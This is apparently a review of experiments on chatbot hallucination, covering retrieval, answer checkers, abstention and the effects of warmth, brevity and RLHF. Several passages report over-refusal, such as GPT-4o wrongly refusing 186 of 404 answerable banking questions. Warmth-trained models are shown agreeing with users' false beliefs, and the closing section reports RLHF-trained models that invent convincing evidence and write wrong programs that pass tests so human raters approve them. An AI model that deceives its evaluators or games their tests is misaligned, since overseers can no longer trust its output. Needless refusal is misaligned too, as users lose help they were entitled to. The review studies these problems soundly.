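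The systems were particularly weak on questions with false premises. One question asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. Many systems accepted the premise and explained the supposed requirement. The main test had only 13 such questions, but a legal expert wrote 142 further questions that included many more. On that set, false-premise questions had a higher rate of faulty answers than general research questions in 10 of 12 comparisons. GPT-5 with keyword search gave faulty answers to 30.8% of the false-premise questions on the GDPR and 15.6% of the general ones. Retrieval may be poorly suited to this problem because a law seldom lists what it doesn't require, so a search may find nothing that contradicts the user.

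Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, but their figures only partly support this. Error rates were lower for questions in the style of ordinary citizens than for those in the style of legal experts in 12 of 16 comparisons, though some of the exceptions showed very large gaps. On the civil code, Llama with keyword search made errors in 80.0% of its answers to citizen-style questions and 26.2% of its answers to expert-style questions.

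Everyday wording could explain that gap, because a keyword search needs the user's words to match the law's. With embedding search, Llama's rate for citizens was only 22.9%. But GPT-5's rate for citizens was 2.9% with the same keyword search, so poor matches may matter less with a stronger model. The citizens' questions also asked for simpler facts, so the study did not isolate the effect of phrasing. To do that, a study would need to ask the same questions in both styles.

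All of this concerns law. Fee schedules and pension rules, like statutes, are general rules with conditions and exceptions, so similar kinds of error are likely in finance, though the error rates can't be assumed to be the same.

### Retrieval in health care

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025. Eighteen examined retrieval, more than any other remedy. In the studies that gave figures, models with retrieval made 30–50% fewer factual errors on medical questions than the same kind of model without it. Combining retrieval with a check on the answer generally worked better than either alone.

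The range is a rough guide at best. The reviewers rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, and they did not pool the results because the studies defined and measured errors too differently. Most of the evidence came from controlled tests, and studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. The range is also relative, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot with retrieval is still wrong.

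*Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Neurosurgery* (Ho, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroBot, a chatbot created at a hospital in Hong Kong to answer patients' questions about operations on blood vessels in the brain. It draws on a small, carefully built collection of documents. Nurses and medical students rated its answers to 306 questions in English and Chinese. The best version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, averaged 5.28 out of 6 for accuracy. About 7% of its ratings were 3 or lower, and most of these were for answers about preparing for surgery or caring for the wound.

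The collection contained less material on those two subjects, and Ho and colleagues expect that adding documents will solve the problem. They also note that wounds vary between patients and that the right advice can be a matter of judgement. Their comparison with a second version of the chatbot suggests that the shortage of material is not the whole explanation. That version, based on the older GPT-3.5, used the same collection, but its low ratings were concentrated in general hospital information and complications after surgery.

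The team added corrected answers to the collection and then asked ten neurosurgical nurses and surgeons to rate 50 responses. Average accuracy was 5.70, and 24 of 26 answers that had originally scored poorly improved, which shows that staff can repair known failures by adding text. The result is weaker evidence about new questions, because the collection now contained answers to many of the questions the system had previously got wrong. No patients took part, so it is also unclear how well the system handles questions as patients phrase them.

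### Accurate answers from unreliable sources

A chatbot that searches the open web draws on whatever the search engine returns, unlike one limited to documents a hospital has chosen. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. According to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the replies contained 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

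Many stem-cell clinics make unsupported claims about conditions such as autism. If a clinic's page promises improvement in autistic children and a chatbot repeats the promise, the answer matches its source but is still false. A check that compares the answer with the cited page would pass it. The link may even make a worried parent more likely to believe the answer, because it looks like independent evidence.

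The study classified links, and the university's account of it doesn't say how often the chatbots' answers were wrong. A chatbot could cite a clinic's page and still explain that the treatment is unproven. The share of links that led to sellers of treatments varied widely, from 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini and 24% for ChatGPT to 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. A chatbot can therefore search the web without relying heavily on commercial sites.

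Sellers can also shape what a search finds. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that no one had asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells so that they would show up in related searches.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks sources by trust before searching. It answers from memory if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it searches trusted archives for the subject, then the open web, and returns an apology if neither supports an answer. On 650 general questions, a small Llama model usually did better with this system than without it, winning up to 84% of comparisons on one set.

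The first step is risky for facts that change, because a model can be highly confident about an old fee and never check the new schedule. Haque and colleagues also found that the system kept making claims based on false premises, as in the legal study. They propose that the system check whether a question can be answered at all before it searches.

### The cost in coverage, delay and upkeep

Systems that stay close to their documents answer fewer questions, but how many fewer varies by system. CustomGPT.ai's product gave few unsupported answers but declined roughly 10% of the questions its documents could answer. The OpenAI product declined only about 2% of those questions and was nearly as good at declining questions its documents could not answer.

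Training a model to abstain can also make it decline many questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only when the documents it is given support the answer. It declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A pension provider's customers might stop using such a chatbot, or switch to one that answers without consulting documents.

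Additional searches and checks also make users wait. The tiered system may draft an answer, split it into claims, score them, search, filter the results, write a new answer and score that too. Users might accept the delay for a question about a medicine but find it irritating for one about branch opening hours. The extra steps do not guarantee a better answer either, as the repeated searches in DeclineCraft showed.

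Someone also has to maintain the documents. Hospital protocols changed while Ho and colleagues were building NeuroBot, and some of the staff who tried the final version noticed outdated information. The team planned to update the collection every six to twelve months. A bank that changes its fees cannot wait that long. Adding the new fee schedule is not enough if the old one stays in the collection, so the bank would need to remove or date every superseded page and then retest the chatbot on the fees that had changed.

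## Experiments that check answers or let the model decline

A model given the right documents can still misread them or add to them, so many developers also check its draft answer. The software can compare several answers to the same question, test each claim against a source, or use a second model to evaluate the draft. If the draft fails, the chatbot can rewrite it, add a warning or decline to answer.

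### Comparing several answers to the same question

An agreement check compares a model's answers to the same question asked several times. The answers can differ because the model picks its words with some randomness, but they should agree if it has learned the fact well and vary if it is guessing. The method needs no documents and works with closed commercial chatbots.

In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales applied the idea to whole passages. Their software generates several more passages from the same model with the same prompt, then compares each sentence of the original with each new passage. The less the new passages support a sentence, the more likely it is to be false. The most accurate version uses a language model for every comparison, which takes a lot of computing. Checking ten sentences against twenty extra passages would take 200 comparisons. The researchers tested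 the method on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, work with the meanings of answers. Their software asks the model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

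H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c, and the sum is over all groups. If the model's token probabilities are available, the software can use each group's total probability instead of its share.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the daily paracetamol limit ten times, giving eight tablets in six answers, twelve in three and six in one. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer would choose a threshold above which the chatbot searches for a source, adds a warning or declines to answer.

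Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wordings. The models are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The step that groups answers by meaning also made mistakes. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated the answers as conflicting.

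Long answers take more steps to check, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. The original model then answered every question three more times. With twelve claims and one question per claim, that would require 36 extra replies.

### Errors that repeat every time

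A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned the wrong paracetamol limit, or calculates it from "two tablets every four hours", all ten answers may be "twelve" and the entropy will be zero. The same happens if a bank's search keeps finding last year's fee schedule. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with these systematic errors. They use "confabulation" for errors that change from one attempt to the next, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, errors that persist however the tester words the question.

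Small models often repeat the same wrong answer. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a set of factual questions, three times each. One model answered "baseball" every time when asked which sport Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays. Among questions that a model never got right, the share with a dominant repeated answer ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and the question set. Disagreement between answers was close to useless for detecting these repeated errors (AUROC 0.34 to 0.55), but it was much better at detecting errors that varied (0.80 to 0.96).

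Much of that gap follows from the definitions, since the researchers sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector based on agreement. When they used separate measures of how much the full replies varied, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, counting an error as repeated only if fifteen random samples all matched the model's most likely answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Agreement checks may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, though the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters.

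A second model can help detect a model's repeated errors, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first one's answers and trained a probe on the second model's activations. On science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations detected its repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations. A pension provider could use an open model this way to check a closed one, but it would need examples with known answers to train the probe.

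Rewording the question can also expose some repeated errors, but not those that persist under every wording.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work, as one of several safeguards that together reduce risk but don't eliminate it. Because agreement checks like this one have limits, at least one of the other safeguards should probably use information from outside the model.

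### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checks use that outside information. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into individual claims, compares each with a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports. The paracetamol reply could be split into three claims: take one or two 500 mg tablets, wait four to six hours between doses, and take no more than twelve tablets in 24 hours. The first two are right and the third is wrong, so the score is 67%. All three claims count equally in the score, although the false daily limit is the dangerous one.

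SAFE, from 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, reads the resulting snippets and decides whether they support the claim. A snippet can seem to confirm a claim that the full page contradicts. The HalluHard judge opens full texts, and it stops searching once a language model decides it has enough evidence.

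Fan and colleagues also tested SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search against their postgraduates' labels. SAFE matched the labels on whether a source supported a claim 81.8% of the time, the OpenAI model 84.9%, and the HalluHard judge 87.9%. All three agreed with the labels less often than the postgraduates had agreed with each other.

Checking claims against sources misses some errors. If advice on sertraline omits the warning against stopping abruptly, there is no claim about stopping to check. For legal questions, HalluHard instructs the model that extracts claims to skip any without a citation, so an uncited false claim would go unchecked. A false claim will also pass if the source itself is wrong, as with a clinic's page promoting stem cells for autism.

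### Checking a claim against the conversation

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for conversations, where a claim may depend on something the chatbot said several turns earlier. For each reply, a language model uses the conversation so far to extract atomic claims, including ones the reply only implies. It compares them with the retrieved document and a running list of claims from earlier turns, and labels each unsupported claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or an abstention. Verified claims and opinions join the list for the next turn, so the checker may later use a wrongly verified claim as evidence.

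The team tested VISTA with eight language models on four collections of dialogues. With GPT-5 as the checker, VISTA correctly classified 87.2% of replies in the BEGIN collection as supported or not, compared with 71.0% for FActScore and 70.0% for a single verdict on the whole reply. On the AIS collection, the three scores were only 60.2%, 59.2% and 57.4%.

Some of the low scores may reflect errors in the test labels. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 replies claim by claim and disagreed with 26.4% of the original labels. In most of these cases, they found an unsupported claim, opinion or expression of doubt in a reply originally labelled as supported. VISTA with GPT-5 matched the new labels on 92.5% of replies, but labelling every reply "unsupported" would have matched 83.3%.

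The list of earlier claims mattered less than one would expect from the design. With DeepSeek-V3 as the checker, removing the list barely changed accuracy on one collection, leaving it at 81.7%. Removing the earlier conversation when extracting claims lowered accuracy to 77.2%. Most replies in these collections depended only on the document supplied for that turn.

Lewis and colleagues therefore tried a set of 500 dialogues, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a checker catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

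| Model doing the checking | Standard VISTA | VISTA with the full conversation | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Standard VISTA with GPT-5 caught only 15% of the contradictions, because splitting replies into claims removed context that the checker needed. For example, one claim placed the assistant's brother in the city and another placed him outside it. On their own, these claims could describe two brothers, but the conversation made clear that there was only one. Adding the full conversation raised the share caught to 86%. GPT-5 did slightly better when it gave a single verdict on the whole reply, so splitting a reply into claims is not always worthwhile with a strong model. Llama's score of 67.0 for single verdicts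 is misleading because the model flagged nearly everything.

### A second model as judge

A model acting as judge can read the documents, conversation and reply together and give one verdict. Cho and colleagues at KakaoBank and the Korean university KAIST built K-FinHallu to test such judges on financial conversations. GPT-4o played both customer and assistant in 202 dialogues based on documents from Korea's financial regulator and consumer agency. Two models then planted errors in copies of the dialogues, one at a time, and people reviewed the results. The final set has 808 samples, half of which contain an error.

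Many of the planted errors were small, such as replacing "credit loan" with "mortgage loan", dropping the word "only", changing a date or contradicting an earlier turn. In others, a model answered without evidence or refused when the documents contained the answer. The table shows how well some of the tested judges found the errors.

| Judge | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were correct | F1 |
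|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 91.2% | 0.849 |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 87.7% | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 69.1% | 0.733 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3% | 85.0% | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 52.0% | 0.674 |

The best judge missed about one error in six. GPT-5 was particularly poor at judging abstentions, correctly labelling only 35% of the cases where an assistant rightly declined because the documents lacked the answer. A bank that used GPT-5 to filter replies might replace correct refusals with guesses. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

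Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on 2,624 similar dialogues, with a short explanation for each verdict. In a test that involved sorting replies into sound answers, errors, justified refusals and unjustified refusals, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. Training took about four hours on eight graphics processors. The result suggests that a bank could run a small, cheap judge. However, GPT-4o had planted all the errors in the training data and half of those in the test, so the trained model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of making mistakes.

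The errors found in a working financial chatbot differ from planted ones. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 responses as faulty, and experts confirmed hallucinations in 224 of the 434 they inspected. If the other flagged responses were similar, about 21.9% of all responses contained a hallucination. Of the 224, 73 involved invented details, 65 were answers without evidence, and only 22 involved wrong numbers. In K-FinHallu, GPT-5 missed 23% to 38% of the errors that added unsupported material, depending on which model had planted them, but only about 15% of those that contradicted the context. A judge could therefore do worse in practice than its overall score suggests.

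Smaller tools also struggle with dialogue. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines two small models trained to recognise whether one text implies another. Its F1 score fell from 0.979 on short questions to 0.739 on dialogue, partly because it reads text in separate blocks and loses the connections between them. When it set aside the 10% of dialogue cases with the lowest confidence, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 71% to 78%, but someone would still have to deal with the cases set aside.

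### Why good checkers raise so many false alarms

A long answer is likely to be free of errors only if the error rate per claim is very low. Fan and colleagues had people check ten replies, which contained about twelve claims each. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right and errors were independent, all twelve would be right about 78% of the time (0.98¹²), so more than one answer in five would contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult answers, so at the same error rate per claim, more answers would be free of errors.

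Suppose a checker examines 1,000 such claims, 20 of which are false. It catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) flag claims that are false. The checker is still useful, because removing every flagged claim would cut the share of false claims from 2% to about 0.2%. But it would also remove 49 true claims, some of which might be warnings the user needed. If the chatbot displayed the alarms instead, about 56% of twelve-claim answers would carry at least one. Users who found that most alarms were mistaken might start to ignore them.

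Half the samples in K-FinHallu contain errors, so its scores make flagged replies look more likely to be wrong than they would be in most products. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply that it flagged about 11% of error-free replies. If it performed equally well where 21.9% of replies contained errors, as in the financial chatbot, about 68% of the replies it flagged would contain errors. If only 2% of all replies contained errors, about 13% of the flagged ones would.

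### The price of checking

Automated checking is cheap. Web searches for judging ten HalluHard replies cost about $0.11, plus the charge for the language model that read the results. The total was about a third of the cost of OpenAI's web-search judge, and both judges took roughly the same time. People checking the same material needed about five minutes per claim. At that rate, reviewing the 67 alarms in the example above would take over five and a half hours.

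Delay is a bigger obstacle in conversation. VISTA took between ten seconds and three minutes, depending on the model, to check one dialogue in the most demanding collection. That is acceptable for testing a chatbot before release but slow for someone waiting for a reply. A full check also needs the finished draft, while chatbots usually display text as they generate it. HalluHard's shortcut of checking only five claims per reply would be unsafe in a live product because the unchecked claims might include a drug dose.

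A developer could save time by checking only claims about doses, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and leaving greetings and general explanations unchecked. This would keep most of a conversation fluent, but the software would need to identify which claims need checking.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A chatbot can also use checks to decide when to decline. Suppose a developer ranks a model's answers by confidence and lets the chatbot give only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. If the confidence measure is useful, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate among the answers given. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, a plot of error rate against coverage would be flat, because declining would remove the same proportion of right and wrong answers. To reduce the error rate without answering fewer questions, the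 developer needs a better confidence measure rather than a different threshold.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to lower the curve for Qwen3 14B. They trained a copy of the model on 8,000 candidate answers to recognise which were right, then used the copy to decide which of the original model's answers to show. They compared this with a filter based on the original model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. The scoring used the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, on a different scale, so answering was worthwhile only above a stated confidence threshold.

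Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered 30.9% of 2,000 trivia questions, up from 20.2% with the filter. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the lower threshold, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector got 16.2% of its answers wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At the higher threshold, the filter answered only two questions, while the selector answered 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong.

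The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those answers wrong, so it scored slightly worse than a program that always abstains. Part of the low score came from strict marking, which rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Correcting the marks on the answers that a person reviewed brought the score closer to zero but did not show that answering was better than abstaining. A clinic could not assume that a selector trained on trivia would work on questions about medicines.

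Terven and colleagues also tried using rewards and penalties to train the model itself to abstain. The results varied too much between runs to show a consistent benefit.

### Asking the model to abstain

Instructions alone can change how readily a chatbot abstains. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. They also added five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed how many correct answers it had withheld.

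The table converts the results for GPT-5 mini into approximate numbers per 1,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. "Confidence cut-off" means showing only the answers in which the model expressed the most confidence, with the cut-off set to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Declined with a correct best guess |
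|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 453 | 517 | 30 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 86 |
| Confidence cut-off | 382 | 182 | 436 | 83 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 226 | 64 | 710 | 257 |

I-CALM prevented more than 300 wrong answers and withheld 86 right ones. The error rate among the answers given fell from 53% to 36%, which is still far too high for medical or financial advice. The simple confidence cut-off did slightly better for this model, but I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, making GPT-5 mini decline 71% of questions and Llama decline 99.8%.

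The models did not follow the announced scoring exactly. With these rewards, answering earns more points on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 70%, yet GPT-5 mini's answers were right only about 64% of the time. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points hardly changed the results, while the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. This fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that stating a penalty does not by itself stop models from guessing. All the questions had short answers, so the experiment does not show whether a model can withhold one doubtful claim from a longer reply.

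Models can refuse needlessly even when they have the right documents. When Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 404 K-FinHallu questions itself, it wrongly refused 186 times and answered without evidence 14 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused only 3 times but answered without evidence 44 times. A bank that compared the two only on answers given without evidence would prefer GPT-4o, even though it wrongly refused nearly half of the questions.

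### What a refusal costs the user

Scoring an abstention as zero assumes that it does no harm. None of these experiments included patients or students, so the harm has to be estimated. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to a patient and a wrong one loses 9. If declining loses no points, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If declining loses 2 points, perhaps because no pharmacy is open, the chatbot should answer when it is at least 70% likely to be right. The right threshold therefore depends on the patient's other options, which the chatbot may not know.

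A chatbot that declines to answer should still tell the user where to get help. Someone who has taken ten paracetamol tablets today and asks whether that is dangerous could lose time if the chatbot only replies "I don't know". Even if it is unsure of the exact limit, it can tell the person to seek urgent medical advice. For a less urgent question, it can decline to give a number, quote the part of the leaflet it found and suggest asking a pharmacist.

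A student stuck on homework usually faces less danger, but after repeated refusals may give up or switch to a chatbot that guesses. In mathematics, a calculation can often show whether an answer is right. The hint about (x + 3)² = 25 led to x = 4, and putting 4 back into the equation gives 49 instead of 25. A tutoring program can do this check almost instantly, reject the hint and try again. A calculation can't provide the date of the student's mock exam, however. If a search of the school's website finds nothing, the chatbot should say so and suggest asking the teacher.

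## Experiments on fluent, warm and brief answers

A chatbot that answers only when its sources support the answer can be unpleasant to use, and people may prefer one that makes more mistakes. Whether accuracy conflicts with good conversation depends on the conversational quality in question. Fluency is how natural, coherent and easy to read an answer is, and warmth is how friendly and caring it seems. Brevity is how short the answer is, and completeness is whether it includes what the user needs to know.

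An answer can have some of these qualities and lack others. "No more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours" is a correct, fluent and brief answer to the question about paracetamol. It isn't warm, and it is incomplete because it leaves out the cold and flu remedies that count towards the limit.

### Fluent conversation with and without sources

Some early chatbots learned from people to make unsupported statements. In 2022, Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied the standard collections of human conversations that researchers used to train chatbots to discuss a supplied text. In one collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, one person could see passages from the encyclopedia and discussed the topic with someone who could not. Human reviewers compared replies from the collections with the supplied text and found that more than 60% contained something the text did not support. Models trained on these conversations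 hallucinated even more often.

Much of this was ordinary small talk. For example, someone given a passage about hiking might reply that they love hiking with their dog. That is natural for a person, but a model that copies the habit will falsely claim to have a dog.

Dziri's team then created FaithDial by having people rewrite the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia to match the passages. Human raters found models trained on FaithDial more cooperative and engaging than models trained on the original conversations. Goswami and Kurra note that FaithDial also supplies examples for training hallucination detectors.

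In a 2023 study, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang asked people to rate answers from four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) for fluency and usefulness, and then to check the citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems whose answers seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

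The researchers suggested that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept the citations accurate but made the answers less fluent or relevant. A bank's chatbot that quotes the rule on "non-sterling cash transactions" word for word would have the same problem. But the researchers compared only four systems, so the pattern could easily be due to other differences between them.

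Newer chatbots write fluently with or without sources, but their citations still failed often in HalluHard, even with web search. HalluHard did not measure how useful people found the answers, so it can't show whether the 2023 pattern persists.

*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities in conversations with distressed users. A language model played the user in 81 situations, such as burnout at work or a breakup. Nine models gave support with and without access to 31 tools for maps, weather, news and other information. Another language model scored the conversations.

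With the tools, the average hallucination rate fell from 43% to 25% of factual content, and it fell for every model. Average fluency rose from 85.9 to 89.3 out of 100. Six models became more fluent, one stayed the same, and two declined by less than half a point.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the benefit. The test counted any factual detail that didn't come from the user or a tool as a hallucination, so the model was penalized even for true statements from memory. The simulated user also expressed doubt whenever the checker detected a hallucination, which could have made those conversations less smooth. Even so, the results give no sign that looking things up makes a chatbot less fluent.

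### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training models to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. They instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

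The original and warm models answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers took the medical questions from an exam and reworded them as everyday requests, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old".

The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. Their error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These increases are substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is a poor guide to the typical effect because all four averages fall below it.

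Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
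| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect of sadness matters most for health advice, because people who ask about symptoms are often worried or upset.

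Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

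Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect, but when users stated a false belief, it lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. A pension provider that adds "be friendly and supportive" to its chatbot's instructions should test the change on customer messages that contain mistaken assumptions as well as on plain questions.

The experiment has limits. All five models are now old, and developers of commercial chatbots use more elaborate training, which could reduce the problem or make it worse. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, except on the conspiracy questions, where a refusal counted as correct. The error rates therefore don't show whether warm models guess more often on questions the originals would have declined to answer. The tests also didn't measure how patients or investors react to a warmer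 adviser.

### Telling a model to be brief

Many companies ask their chatbots for short answers, which cost less and appear sooner. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems, studied the effect of such requests on 17 models. They turned satirical news stories and similar material into 876 serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the chatbot named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.

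About half of the questions came with an instruction to be brief, and the rest with a neutral instruction or none. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply had presented the satire as fact. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also accepted a brief reply that the model was not aware of any such event.

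Three of the four English instructions to be brief told the model that it "must answer" the question, compared with one of the four neutral versions. The demand for an answer may have affected some models as much as the limit on length did. A fairer test would ask for brevity but allow the model to say that the question is mistaken.

Brevity and agreement with the user also seem to be separate problems, so a developer who fixes one can't assume that the other is fixed. In another part of the study, users stated false claims with varying confidence, and a more confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting them. The three Claude models were not among those ten, but all three did worse when told to be brief. Qwen 2.5 Max and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

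The questions were designed to mislead, so the drops are weak evidence about short answers to ordinary questions. Giskard's later tests of newer models had mixed results. Giskard (2025) found that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Hugging Face's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that more capable models did better on misinformation, the type of question used in the brevity experiment.

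Shorter answers can also be more accurate but less complete, as the drop in GPT-6 Sol's HealthBench score suggests. Such an answer might contain no errors but leave out a warning the patient needs.

### Training on what people prefer

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a chatbot to give the replies people prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training may reward convincing answers even when they are wrong.

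*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The second task was to write a computer program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the stories, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read in that time. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs.

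Training raised the share of answers that people approved but barely changed the share that were right. The table shows how often people accepted the models' answers to questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
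| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model made up evidence that readers found more convincing, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones passed more of the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

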